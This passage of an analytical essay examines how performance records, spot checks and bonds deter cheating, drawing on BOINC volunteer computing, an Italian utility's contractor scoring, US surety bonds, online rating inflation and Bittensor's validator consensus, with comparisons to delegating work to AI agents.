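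Arantes, Friedman and colleagues describe an earlier version of the rule, which reduced checking more slowly, in *Probabilistic Byzantine Tolerance for Cloud Computing*. BOINC started each host with an estimated error rate of 0.1, multiplied it by 0.95 after each correct checked result, and added 0.1 after each incorrect one. The server checked every result while the estimate *E* was above 0.05, and checked with probability √(*E*/0.05) once it fell below that. A host needed 14 correct results before any of its jobs could go unchecked. After 100 correct results, the server still checked about 11% of the host's work, compared with 1% under the later rule.

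Arantes and colleagues simulated this rule and two of their own. The best-performing rule raised a host's score by 20% for a correct result and lowered it by 40% for a wrong one. When the scheduler required 97% confidence in each result, a bad host that returned a false answer one time in ten could slow the system down for five times as long as one that always returned false answers. At 99.9% confidence, it could do so for twice as long.

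Volunteers may also change the program that a record describes. Some projects let them compile their own version of the scientific program, and the Debian code identifies these versions only by the type of processor they use. A volunteer could apparently build a good record with one version and keep it after installing another, much as the owner of an AI agent can replace the model behind an established name.

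A host's record affects how BOINC checks its results much more than whether it gets work. When choosing jobs for a host, the server considers the host's software, memory, speed and likely finishing time, but mostly ignores its past accuracy. Projects can separately label hosts as "reliable" and give them reissued jobs that need a quick answer. *Trusted Computer?* (2012), a discussion among World Community Grid volunteers, relays the conditions for that label from the project's chief architect. They include five valid results in a row and permission to receive the full daily quota of 120 jobs.

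### Sarmenta's credibility formula

Luis Sarmenta, a computer scientist at MIT who coined the term "volunteer computing", studied sabotage before BOINC existed. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2001) starts with voting, which reduces errors exponentially as the number of copies of each job grows but requires the project to do all the work at least twice. Voting also works badly when there are many saboteurs. If 10% of hosts give the same false answer, a vote among three hosts is wrong 2.8% of the time and a vote among five is wrong 0.9% of the time. If 40% do, those votes are wrong 35% and 32% of the time.

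The alternative to voting is spot-checking, in which the server occasionally gives a host a job with a known answer and can blacklist the host if it fails. If a tenth of all jobs are spot checks, the project takes about 11% longer to finish its real work. The error rate falls in inverse proportion to the amount of work done, which is slower than with voting but uses much less computing.

Credibility-based fault tolerance combines the two. The server estimates the probability that each result is correct and keeps sending out copies until the estimate passes a target. To derive the estimate for one host, suppose that a share *f* of all hosts are saboteurs and that each falsifies a random share *s* of its jobs. A saboteur passes *k* spot checks with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. If the project blacklists every host that fails, the chance that a host with *k* passes gives a wrong answer next is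 at most

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *s*(1 − *s*)^*k*.

A saboteur maximises this by falsifying one job in *k* + 1. Even then, the second factor stays below 1/(*ek*), where *e* is about 2.718. The host's credibility, which is the probability that its next result is correct, is therefore at least

1 − *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/(*ek*).

Suppose a fifth of hosts are saboteurs and the project wants to be 99.9% sure of each answer. The number of matching results it needs depends on how many spot checks the hosts have passed:

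| Spot checks each host has passed | Credibility of one result | Matching results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 |
| 2 | 95.4% | 3 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 2 |
| 92 | 99.9% | 1 |

The method thus duplicates work where the server has the least information about the hosts. But it needs a value for *f*, which nobody can observe directly. If half of the hosts are saboteurs, the bound on the error rate is four times higher than in this example.

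The derivation also assumes that a saboteur cheats at a constant rate. Build-then-defect breaks that assumption, because an owner can pass 92 spot checks honestly and then falsify every result. If one job in ten is still a spot check, the project accepts an average of nine false results before the host fails a check. That average doesn't depend on the length of the host's record, whereas in BOINC it grows with the record. The project can limit the damage further by discarding the host's recent unchecked results, if it has kept them.

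A banned saboteur can return by opening a new account, which is called whitewashing, but the account starts at a newcomer's 80% credibility, and the project again needs several matching results to trust its work. Sarmenta tested the mechanisms with Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a process many times with random inputs, on Bayanihan, a volunteer computing system that ran in web browsers. Saboteurs in such simulations follow a programmed strategy and don't look for weaknesses in the rules.

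### Hosts that lie together

The table of matching results also assumes that saboteurs don't coordinate. Colluders can give the correct answer whenever an honest host has a copy of the job, and return the same wrong answer only when they hold every copy, so the server never receives conflicting results. Watanabe, Fukushi and Horiguchi (2009) proposed a mechanism to resist collusion because the usual voting schemes don't work against it.

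Arantes and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that if a fifth of the hosts collude and each job goes to four hosts chosen at random, a colluder does 624 valid computations for every false one. That figure is too high because, although one job in 625 does go entirely to colluders, a colluder that receives a job already holds one of the four copies. The other three also go to colluders in one of every 125 jobs it receives, so it does 124 valid computations for each false one. With BOINC's usual two copies, it does only four valid computations for each false one, and the colluders corrupt 4% of all jobs.

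They also point out that many calculations approach the right answer by repeated approximation and will recover from a false intermediate value after a short delay. In such calculations, colluders who do mostly honest work may help a project more than they harm it. A search for a rare signal doesn't correct itself this way, because one false "nothing found" can hide the discovery.

BOINC does not send two copies of a job to the same volunteer account, so computers on one account cannot confirm each other's results. A person can get around this by creating several accounts, known as Sybil identities.

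### Cheating for credit

Volunteers earn credit, a measure of the computing they have done, but no money from most projects. Individuals and teams compete for credit on public leaderboards, and some volunteers have cheated to get more of it.

In *The cheating thread* (2005), on the forum of the protein-modelling project Rosetta@home, a volunteer searched public statistics for suspicious hosts. Computers with one type of processor usually scored about 1,320 and 1,590 on two speed tests, but some reported 1,735 and 6,562. Inflated speeds could earn more credit because projects could use them to calculate how much a job deserved. In *Faulty Computers or Modified BOINC ??* (2011), on LHC@home, volunteers noticed huge credit totals and suspected false running times. One said falsifying them was very easy and admitted having done it, while another suggested an innocent error with a computer's date.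 *Trojan used by dishonest BOINC cruncher* (2007) discusses a participant who used malicious software. One poster said the problem had been dealt with more than a month earlier.

Projects punished some participants after the fact. Rosetta@home cancelled one volunteer's credit in 2006. In *What happened with the credits here?*, groundhog (2006) asked for an explanation on behalf of the volunteer's team and warned that many members were considering leaving. A penalty without published reasons can drive away honest volunteers as well.

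BOINC's design also makes cheating harder. The server grants credit only for results that pass validation. When several hosts complete the same job, it averages the credit they claim, giving outliers less weight, and grants them all that average. Some programs test whether numbers are prime and nearly always return "no", so a host could answer "no" every time without doing the work. To prevent this, Anderson proposes requiring extra output that depends on the intermediate steps.

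These cases come from forum posts and don't show how common cheating was. Anderson doesn't report how often BOINC projects accept wrong results. He notes that BOINC's validation methods are hard to study in the field, so researchers have relied on simulation. The evidence that the system works is mostly indirect, in that dozens of projects have used its results in published science over many years.

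### Conditions that AI tasks lack

A short program can check whether two honest hosts agree, because they return nearly the same numbers when given the same job. But two good summaries of a contract may share hardly a sentence, so someone has to judge whether they are equivalent, and a language model doing this may make the same errors as the writers. Some volunteer projects already have a mild version of this problem. A volunteer, computezrmle, could not find any completed MilkyWay@home job of one type that had needed only one result, even though adaptive replication was apparently enabled. Another volunteer guessed that the project required a second result whenever a job explored settings nobody had yet confirmed. Much of the work people want from AI agents is new in the same way.

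BOINC can also repeat a job safely, because a duplicated calculation only wastes some electricity. Repeating an AI agent's job can do more harm, for example by paying a supplier twice. Deadlines of several weeks suit a scientific archive but would be too long for a customer waiting for an answer.

Projects can also get by with light penalties and no bonds because a fake result earns only points on a leaderboard. Anderson mentions that one virtual currency already rewards volunteers for BOINC computing. Once credit is worth money, the same 45% of faked work becomes income, while the penalty for being caught doesn't change.

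One server controls each project. It assigns jobs to hosts, determines when to check results, and builds every record from results it has compared itself. Volunteers can choose a project or a field of science, but they can't bid for easy jobs or vouch for each other. An open market of AI agents lacks most of this control, and its records have to come from parties with a stake in their contents.

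## Scores and bonds for human suppliers

A volunteer who cheats a BOINC project risks little more than leaderboard points. Contractors and freelancers depend on their work for income, so they respond to a performance record or a bond more as the owner of a paid AI agent might. Field evidence comes from an Italian utility, US federal construction and an online labour market.

### An Italian utility scores its contractors

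Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome, and hires outside firms to maintain its power grid. In 2007, after some deadly accidents, it changed how its engineers inspected those firms' work sites. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) follows the results over ten years, through 8,974 inspections of 73 contractors.

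Before 16 October 2007, inspectors wrote a memo about each site. From that date, they marked each item on a fixed list of 136 as pass, fail or impossible to inspect. The list covered materials and machinery, safety measures such as helmets and warning signs, and the legal status of the workers. A typical visit dealt with about 34 items. To limit bribery and bias, Acea chose the sites at random each week and drew each three-person team at random from about twelve engineers.

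At first, Acea did not tell suppliers why the inspections had changed. On 20 December it announced that future contracts would depend partly on the results, and it held four more meetings over the next 13 months to explain how. Each firm learned its own score in private and saw the distribution of all firms' scores. The score was the weighted share of items that a firm had passed in the previous 12 months. It would count for 25% of a bid's total, and price would count for 75%. At those weights, a firm whose score was ten percentage points above a rival's could charge about €17,000 more on a contract with a maximum price of €500,000 and still match the rival's total.

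Suppliers passed about 25% of the inspected items before the announcement and more than 80% by the first auction that used the scores, in mid-2010. The rate later settled at around 90% and stayed there until the data end in 2017. Pass rates for three groups of items were as follows:

| Period | How Acea awarded contracts | Documentation | Execution of work | Site safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Price alone | 33% | 19% | 31% |
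| After the announcement | Price alone | 65% | 84% | 75% |
| Scoring auctions, 2010–2011 | Price and past score | 84% | 97% | 92% |
| After the scoring auctions | Price, with power to suspend work | 93% | 98% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came while price alone still decided who won, so the new auction rule cannot have caused it by sending work to better firms. After the announcement, 36 of the 70 earlier bidders stopped bidding, but they dropped out gradually and the firms that stayed improved too. Pass rates jumped by 20 percentage points at the first announcement, and by 19.5 points when Andreyanov and colleagues compared each firm only with itself. This is discipline in the sense used earlier, because the same suppliers changed how they worked once they knew how Acea planned to use the record.

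The scores had much less effect on which firms got the work. In 34 auctions from early 2011, every bidder had a score above 76 out of 100. Winners averaged 89.9, compared with 87.8 across all bids.

Suppliers also paid attention to the formula. Before the announcement, they were most likely to fail the items with the largest weights, and afterwards they were most likely to pass them. To check whether suppliers had done this by neglecting what inspectors did not check, Andreyanov and colleagues compared blackouts, which were not part of the score, at Acea and other large electricity distributors. Relative to the others, Acea's customers had about 43 fewer minutes of long blackouts a year, which the researchers value at €6.6 million. (One passage in the paper gives 43 hours, but the €6.6 million is consistent only with minutes.) Planned power cuts rose by about 20 minutes, probably because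 of extra maintenance. Acea's water business was outside the reform, and its leakage did not improve relative to other water companies.

The pass rates have no comparison group, and the baseline covers only about two months. Suppliers may have been getting used to the new checklist during that time, although this would not explain why they improved most on the items with the largest weights. In the blackout comparison, only Acea introduced scoring, so other changes it made to its electricity business after 2007 could have contributed to the result.

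The evidence on safety is weaker because Andreyanov and colleagues did not measure whether accidents fell. They used an engineers' rule of thumb, that one death occurs for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses, to estimate a benefit of €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year. The estimate counts four deaths per fatal accident because four workers are usually on site. With one death per accident, the benefit would be about €0.9 million to €1.3 million a year.

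### Who paid for the better work

Acea did not appear to pay more for the better work. Andreyanov and colleagues measured how far winning bids fell below the maximum price, relative to similar auctions by other public buyers. After the announcement, these discounts grew by 6 to 7 percentage points, so Acea was paying less. Firms apparently bid low because inspectors visited only firms with a current contract, so a firm had to win one to start building a score. Discounts returned to about their old level once most firms had good scores, then grew again during and after the scoring auctions. The estimates for those last two periods are harder to interpret, because the new auction rules also changed how firms bid and whether they took part.

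The researchers think this happened because scoring made the auctions more competitive. When only price counts, a cheap firm can easily beat a careful but expensive one. Scoring reduces that advantage, so the cheap firm has to cut its margin to be confident of winning. Using a statistical model of the 2011 auctions, they estimate that scoring raised the winner's costs slightly and lowered its profit by about 12%, or €1,100 per auction, while the price Acea paid hardly changed. Suppliers therefore bore much of the cost of the reform, including what they had already spent to improve their scores, which the profit figure leaves out.

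They objected, and Acea's lawyers disagreed over whether Italian and EU rules allowed a buyer to score a supplier's history instead of its bid. Acea dropped the scores from its auctions in 2011, after using them only 35 times. Inspections continued, and inspectors gained the power to suspend a contract over serious problems. Compliance stayed near 90%. The threat of suspension may have kept it there, or firms may have kept using the better equipment and working methods they had already paid for.

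Acea's contracts had always included financial penalties for bad work, but the company never enforced them because Italian courts were too inefficient, so the bond *B* in the earlier inequality, *p*(*B* + *V*) > *g*, was effectively zero. Suppliers improved because inspections were frequent and they wanted the next contract (*V*).

### Bonds backed by an insurer

US federal construction relies more heavily on *B*. Since 1935, the Miller Act has required bonds on most federal construction contracts above a certain value (Walters and Lewton, 2020). The contractor needs a performance bond, which protects the government if the contractor fails to do the work, and a payment bond, which protects the subcontractors and suppliers the contractor owes money to. An insurance company, called the surety, issues the bonds and charges a premium.

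If the contractor runs into financial trouble, the surety often pays to have the project finished. According to the law firm Williams Kastner, the surety may advance money to the contractor or pay the subcontractors and suppliers, and it then tries to recover its loss. These payments can keep a half-built project going with many of the same people. Slashing an AI agent's deposit punishes the agent but doesn't get the work done unless the delegator uses the money to hire a replacement.

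A surety has good reason to study a contractor's finances and past projects before it issues a bond. It can refuse a firm that looks risky or charge it more, and a firm that no surety will back cannot take the contract. This screening is a form of selection. Once work begins, the surety also has reason to monitor progress, because a problem is usually cheaper to fix before the contractor runs out of money. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018), in *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, call this private oversight and contrast it with checks by government contracting offices.

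*Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022) used variation in the legal threshold for requiring bonds to study whether bonds work, with data on US government contracts from 2005 to 2015. Comparing bonded with unbonded contracts would provide little evidence, because bonded contracts are larger and large projects can run late for many other reasons.

For example, the threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2010. A $120,000 contract needed bonds only before the change, while a $90,000 contract never needed them and a $200,000 contract always did. If delays on contracts of around $120,000 grow compared with delays on the smaller and larger ones, the loss of the bond is the likely cause. This inference fails if something else changed for those contracts at the same time, or if officials began to keep contracts just below the new threshold to avoid the paperwork.

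Giuffrida and Rovigatti found that performance bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. They estimate savings of about 4% of the budget for federal construction and 16% for mid-size projects, after subtracting the bond premiums that contractors include in their prices. The evidence is strongest for contracts near the size threshold above which bonds are required, so the effect on very large projects is less certain. The same threshold applies to payment bonds, though the Public Contracting Institute (2023) notes that smaller contracts have other payment protections. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because subcontractors were more confident of being paid.

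Giuffrida and Rovigatti say their evidence that sureties work through selection and monitoring is only suggestive, which limits what their result implies for AI agents. Most proposals for agents replace the surety with a deposit from the agent's owner. A deposit can discourage cheating, but it does not add an expert third party who examines the agent beforehand and loses money if they judge badly. If most of the benefit in construction comes from the surety's judgement, a deposit of the same size would achieve much less.

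### When most workers have five stars

Acea paid trained engineers to judge its suppliers, but online marketplaces usually rely on customer ratings, which can become less informative over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire remote workers for jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. In six years, the share of workers who received a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data.

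If ratings ranked workers correctly, an employer that picked only workers with perfect scores would at first have chosen from the best third. With 85% of workers at the maximum score, the same rule would exclude only the worst 15%.

Ratings might have risen because workers improved or because the platform got better at matching them with jobs. To distinguish these explanations from falling standards, Filippas and colleagues used a second set of ratings. For a time, the platform also asked employers for private ratings, which it did not show to workers or future employers. The average private rating fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more, while almost no employers rated a worker well in private and poorly in public.

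For another comparison, the researchers trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose, so employers probably were somewhat more satisfied, but the actual ratings rose far more. By this estimate, lower standards accounted for over half of the increase. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, put the share at 35–45% or more. Employers also gave more stars to work they described in the same words. Those who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If employers had also become more generous in what they wrote, the text-based estimate would understate the inflation.

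An employer who gives a low rating risks the worker complaining, criticising them elsewhere or refusing to help with the job later. The employer may also feel bad about damaging someone's income. Workers on this platform could not retaliate with a low rating of their own, because the platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time.

These pressures explain why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues explain the rise by pointing out that the meaning of a rating depends on the ratings other workers get. When the average worker has four stars, another four-star rating does no harm. As more workers reach five, a four starts to look like a warning, so an employer who doesn't want to hurt the worker gives a five instead. This raises the average and makes the next four-star rating more damaging.

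After ten months, the platform began publishing the private ratings as averages over batches of jobs. Workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating, so retaliation remained difficult. But the ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. This suggests that employers were reluctant to harm workers even when the workers could not identify them, and that anonymity alone would not keep ratings honest.

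The platform already had rules that made scores harder to manipulate. Employers could rate a worker only after completing a transaction, larger jobs counted for more, and a separate score covered the last six months. None of these rules gave an honest employer a reason to report bad work.

Rating inflation also complicates the deterrence formula, which treats *p* and *V* as independent. Suppose a platform makes ratings more important, so that a bad one costs a worker $300 in future business instead of $150. If employers respond by reporting half as many failures, the chance of a penalty falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the expected loss is still $37.50. Automated tests that compare an output with a known answer would avoid this problem, because their results don't depend on the size of the penalty. A company that rates a supplier it depends on may still be lenient, even if an AI agent submits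 the rating.

The pass rates at Acea rose further and faster than the star ratings, and on their own they could also reflect more lenient inspectors. The fall in blackouts makes leniency a much less likely explanation for the higher pass rates on the quality of electrical work. Acea's inspectors also answered easier questions than the employers did, such as whether a worker was wearing a helmet, and they worked in teams whose membership kept changing.

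### Identity, courts, inspectors and entry

A construction firm has a registered name, equipment and a history that other buyers can look up. Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues analyse in *Should I Share or Should I Not?* whether public agencies should share their blacklists of bad contractors. Sharing increases the punishment, because a firm loses the business of every agency at once, but it works only if each agency can recognise the firm when it bids again.

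The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals has ruled that the bonding clause applies to US government construction contracts by operation of law, even if an official left it out. Unpaid suppliers can sue on a payment bond within a year of their last work, according to GSA, the federal government's property and purchasing agency. A surety that has paid for a contractor's failure can pursue the contractor for more than the premium it collected. A smart contract can slash a deposit without waiting for a court, but it cannot recover losses beyond the deposit.

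Acea's engineers made an average of about 14 visits per contract. The typical contract was worth roughly half a million euros or more, enough to justify expert inspection, and Acea reported that the new inspections cost no more than the old ones. A delegator could not afford to check a five-dollar summary as closely. It would have to inspect a small sample of jobs or use a cheaper, less accurate check.

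Entry was also slow, with only three firms bidding for the first time after the announcement. To avoid putting newcomers at a disadvantage, Acea gave any firm with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average score of the other bidders. *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) found in a laboratory experiment that some ways of rewarding past performance keep new suppliers out, while better designs may not. Acea's rule was safe with so few newcomers, but if it were applied to agents and a new identity cost almost nothing, an owner could raise an agent's below-average score by registering it again.

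## Bittensor's market for machine-learning work

Bittensor is a network that pays for machine-learning work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Participants called miners do the work, such as answering prompts or generating images. Unlike Acea, which could send its own engineers to inspect its suppliers, Bittensor relies on strangers, called validators, to test and score the miners. A program on the network's blockchain then turns the scores into payments. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, the former Google engineer Jacob Steeves and the computer scientist Ala Shaabana founded Bittensor in 2019, and the network launched in January 2021.

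Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of task. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, when Bittensor's TAO token had a market value of about $3.4 billion. Miners and validators each receive 41% of a subnet's tokens, and the other 18% goes to the subnet's owner, who defines the task and the tests. The network creates these tokens itself, so a miner can earn them even if no customer uses its work. Unlike a company, which is harmed when it accepts a bad contract summary, a validator that overrates a miner loses money only if other validators disagree.

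### One scoring round

Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. Its scores count in proportion to its stake, the number of tokens that it and its backers have placed behind it. The example below applies the formulas in *Yuma Consensus*, Bittensor's guide to the rule that combines the scores. In the example, the owner of miner Z secretly owns validator C.

| | A's score (40% of stake) | B's score (35%) | C's score (25%) | Ceiling | Share of miners' pay |
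|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 49.1% |
| Miner Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| Miner Z | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20.2% |

A miner's ceiling is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake all meet or exceed. Z's ceiling is 0.2, because A and C together hold 65% of the stake and both give Z at least 0.2, while only C gives it more. The rule therefore cuts C's score for Z from 0.8 to 0.2. Z's stake-weighted total is then 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.165. The totals for X and Y are 0.400 and 0.250, so Z gets 0.165/0.815, or 20.2%, of the miners' pay. Without the ceiling, it would have received 31.5%.

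C's exaggeration also reduces its own pay. Under the default settings, and ignoring an adjustment that spreads changes over several rounds, A receives 49.1% of the validators' pay, B 38.7% and C 12.3%. If the subnet distributes 100 tokens, C and Z together earn 13.3. They would have earned 17.6 if C had given the same scores as A, so the false score costs their owner about a quarter of that income.

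The rule would treat C the same way if Z were the best miner and the other validators had missed it. In principle, a validator that spots a good miner early builds up a claim on the miner's later success. But the default penalty ignores any part of a score above the ceiling, which leaves little reward for being right before everyone else. The technical version of Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* acknowledges that the full penalty may be undesirable for validators exploring new miners, and subnet owners can reduce it.

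The ceiling protects honest participants only while they hold most of the stake. If C held 55%, A 25% and B 20%, the same scores would give Z 72% of the miners' pay and C 77% of the validators' pay. In Bittensor's own simulations of networks with 512 participants, even an attacker with 40% of the stake who supplied 30% of the useful work could gain a majority over time if honest scores varied widely.

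### How low-scoring miners lose their places

Bittensor's guide for miners describes a typical subnet as having 256 places, of which validators can hold at most 64. When every place is full and someone new registers, the network removes the participant with the lowest earnings. According to Bittensor's *immunity_period*, newcomers are normally safe from removal for 4,096 blocks, or about 13.7 hours, and the subnet owner's place is permanently protected. If participants tie for the lowest earnings, the network removes the oldest.

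Bittensor ranks miners against each other and sets no minimum standard. A useless miner keeps its place if nobody wants to join, and a newcomer to a full subnet pushes out a miner even if all of them are good. If the protection period for newcomers is too short, good ones may lose their places before validators have tested them properly. If it is long and many people register, most of the subnet can become protected. Once ten or fewer unprotected places would remain, the network removes the lowest-earning protected participant instead of an unprotected one.

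Each place belongs to a cryptographic key, so the owner of a removed miner can register another key and start again without the old record. To whitewash a record this way, the owner must pay a new registration fee and spend time building up earnings from zero. The fee rises after each registration and falls between them. Miners never get it back, even if they do good work, so it makes a new identity more expensive but cannot serve as a penalty for a particular bad job.

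The network recalculates payments every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, so they change faster than places do. Bittensor thus continually moves income away from low-scoring miners, but its consensus rule does not reassign unfinished jobs from one miner to another.

Bittensor can also remove whole subnets. Under the rules in its *Subnet Deregistration*, a new subnet replaces the one with the lowest smoothed token price among those past a four-month protection period. That price reflects what traders will pay for the token, which may have little to do with how often the subnet's miners give correct answers.

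### What stake buys

In earlier sections, a bond was a deposit that a delegatee could lose for bad work. Bittensor's documents use "stake", "bond" and "slashing" differently. A validator's "bond" with a miner is a calculated share in that miner's success, which determines the validator's pay. "Slashing" reduces these bonds and the resulting rewards. In the example, C earned less than its stake would normally have brought, but it kept every token it started with. The model in Bittensor's technical document adds each round's earnings to a participant's stake and never subtracts anything for bad scoring, so C's share of the vote shrinks only because the honest validators' stakes grow faster.

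*Bittensor (TAO)*, a fact sheet from the staking provider Kiln, confirms this reading. It lists slashing as "None" and says holders can withdraw their TAO at any time. Miners don't need a stake, since the formula for their pay contains only the validators' stakes and scores.

Stake in Bittensor therefore gives its holders influence. In the inequality *p*(*B* + *V*) > *g*, the bond *B* is zero for both miners and validators, so deterrence depends on *V*, the future earnings they would lose. A large holder also has some reason to protect the token's price, but a fall in the price hurts honest holders just as much, and a dishonest validator can withdraw its stake before others discover what it did.

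xTAO (2026), a company that runs a Bittensor validator, reports that "Conviction Locks", introduced in 2026, let subnet owners lock their stake for a set period to show long-term commitment. Owners can't withdraw the stake during that period and bear the loss if the token's price falls, but xTAO describes no rule under which they forfeit it for bad work.

### Stake, scores and rewards in two years of data

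*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the first large study of how these rules work in practice. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which also develops decentralised AI. They collected 6.66 million daily records for 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets active at the time, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Each record included a wallet's stake, its reward and a score called trust, which they used to measure performance.

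Stake was highly concentrated. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of it, and they held less than half in only three subnets. The top 1% of wallets by reward received a median of 24% of rewards. The stake figures overstate the concentration among voters because they include many miners, who don't need to hold stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held about 65% on average.

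Lui and Sun also calculated how many wallets would have to cooperate to control 51% of a subnet's stake. In daily records, the median was about 1–2% of wallets, or roughly three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, though a few holders dominated some of the largest ones too. A validator's voting stake can come from many backers, so votes may be more concentrated than ownership. But the validator decides how to use those votes, and the ceiling on false scores fails when a dishonest group controls half of the subnet's votes.

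To see what rewards depended on, they calculated correlations within each subnet, where 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship:

| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Trust score and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |
| Stake and trust score | 0.45–0.65 | about 0 |

From these numbers they conclude that stake drives rewards and that the network pays little for quality. The result for validators is expected, because their pay formula multiplies their scores by their stake. The conclusion is much less secure for miners, because a miner's own stake doesn't enter its pay formula. The correlation may arise because successful miners keep some of their earnings as stake.

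The trust score is a larger problem because a miner could have perfect trust even if every validator agreed its work was poor. Bittensor defines a miner's trust as the share of its stake-weighted score that remains after the rule applies the ceiling. In the worked example, Y has a perfect trust score of 1 because no validator scored it above the ceiling. X earns more but has a trust score of only 0.92 because B scored it above the ceiling. Rewards could therefore follow quality closely and still correlate weakly with trust, so the study can't establish whether better work earned higher rewards.

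This also weakens one of Lui and Sun's proposed remedies. They recalculated past rewards giving trust more weight, and in the most extreme version the correlation between trust and miners' rewards rose by up to 0.36. Paying purely by trust would benefit miners who did poor work and whose scores nobody disputed.

A more useful proposal is to cap the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. An attacker would then need about 20% of the wallets in a typical subnet instead of 1–2%. This calculation assumes that large holders would not respond, but they could split their stake among several wallets, limited mainly by the number of validator places and the cost of registering.

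The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before an upgrade called Dynamic TAO changed how the network divides new TAO among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. The upgrade instead based shares on a valuation of each subnet, determined by what holders stake in it. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration but left its effects for later research.

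### Validators that copy scores

Testing miners costs money, and a validator can avoid the expense by copying scores that others have published. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that copying can even earn more than honest testing. The copier submits the stake-weighted median of everyone's scores, so it agrees with the consensus more closely than most validators that did their own tests. In the example above, a small validator that submitted the three ceilings as its scores would earn about 11% more per token than B, which tested the miners itself and disagreed slightly with A.

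New validators have another reason to copy. As Taostats' *Weight Copying* points out, they need good returns to attract backers, but they need a large stake to get good results. If copying spreads, a few validators do all the real testing while the others repeat their mistakes. The scores then appear to have broad support but contain little independent information.

The developers counter score copying with a scheme called commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores, which become readable only after a set delay. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* says that even the validator that submitted the scores cannot decrypt them early. Copiers therefore have to use old scores, which costs them money if the miners' ranking has since changed. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* gives the default delay as about 72 minutes. The feature is on by default for new subnets, but owners can switch it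 off.

The Opentensor Foundation, then Bittensor's main developer, tested the idea in a working paper, *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), before introducing it. The test used about two days of real scores and stakes from 30 subnets and added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest consensus. The foundation varied the delay up to almost 23 hours and compared the copier's return per token with the median validator's.

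A long enough delay pushed the copier's return below the median in 20 of the 30 subnets, but no delay tested did so in the other ten. The current default of 72 minutes was long enough in only five. A copier that gave up and backed another validator would typically pay it an 18% commission, so copying remained worthwhile unless its return fell below 82% of the median, which didn't happen in any of the 30 subnets.

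Longer delays also mean that the network takes longer to recognise good new miners, which may lose their places before that happens. The paper recommends extending new miners' protection period to match the delay. Bittensor's developers concede that nothing can prevent copying where the ranking of miners hardly changes, and they say subnet owners should design tasks that require continual improvement. This may suit a competition to build better models, but a delegator that wants the same reliable service every day would prefer a stable ranking.

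The working paper also suggests inserting occasional tests with known answers, like the spot checks in volunteer computing. However, rare tests need large penalties, and Bittensor has no deposit that participants can forfeit. For tasks with no known answer, such as writing summaries, the paper proposes paying validators according to how well their reports predict other validators' reports, but it did not test this.

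Later changes may have reduced the advantage of copying. The *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a new version of the consensus rule that adjusts each validator's claim on each miner separately and stops penalising validators merely for being small. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports a claim by TrustedStake, a firm that stakes tokens for customers, that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators had become negligible. TrustedStake, which was promoting its own service at the time, credited both its own balancing system and the protocol's defences. Even if the claim is right, copiers still have an advantage because they avoid the cost of testing.

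### Whether the work became more reliable

*HadAgent* (2026), which proposes a rival way to verify AI work on a blockchain, criticises Bittensor's consensus as "fundamentally subjective". Bittensor's developers accept the description and argue that their market requires subjective judgement. A storage network can demand cryptographic proof that a computer still holds a file, but no comparable proof exists that an image or answer is good, and Bittensor produces too much output for people to review. It relies instead on agreement among well-funded validators. This can expose a minority that lies, but not the shared errors that language-model judges are prone to.

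According to xTAO, a Bittensor upgrade in May 2026 doubled the maximum number of subnets to 256 and directed more of the rewards to the best-performing ones. The company expects this to improve quality but offers no measurement. A small group still controls the software that enforces the rules. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* says the Rao Foundation runs the computers that maintain the blockchain, and only the holders of three administrative roles, known as the Triumvirate, can upgrade it. In June 2026, Steeves published a roadmap for full decentralisation by around December 2027. Until then, the Triumvirate could change the rules in response to a takeover by dishonest stakeholders, but participants have to trust it with that power.

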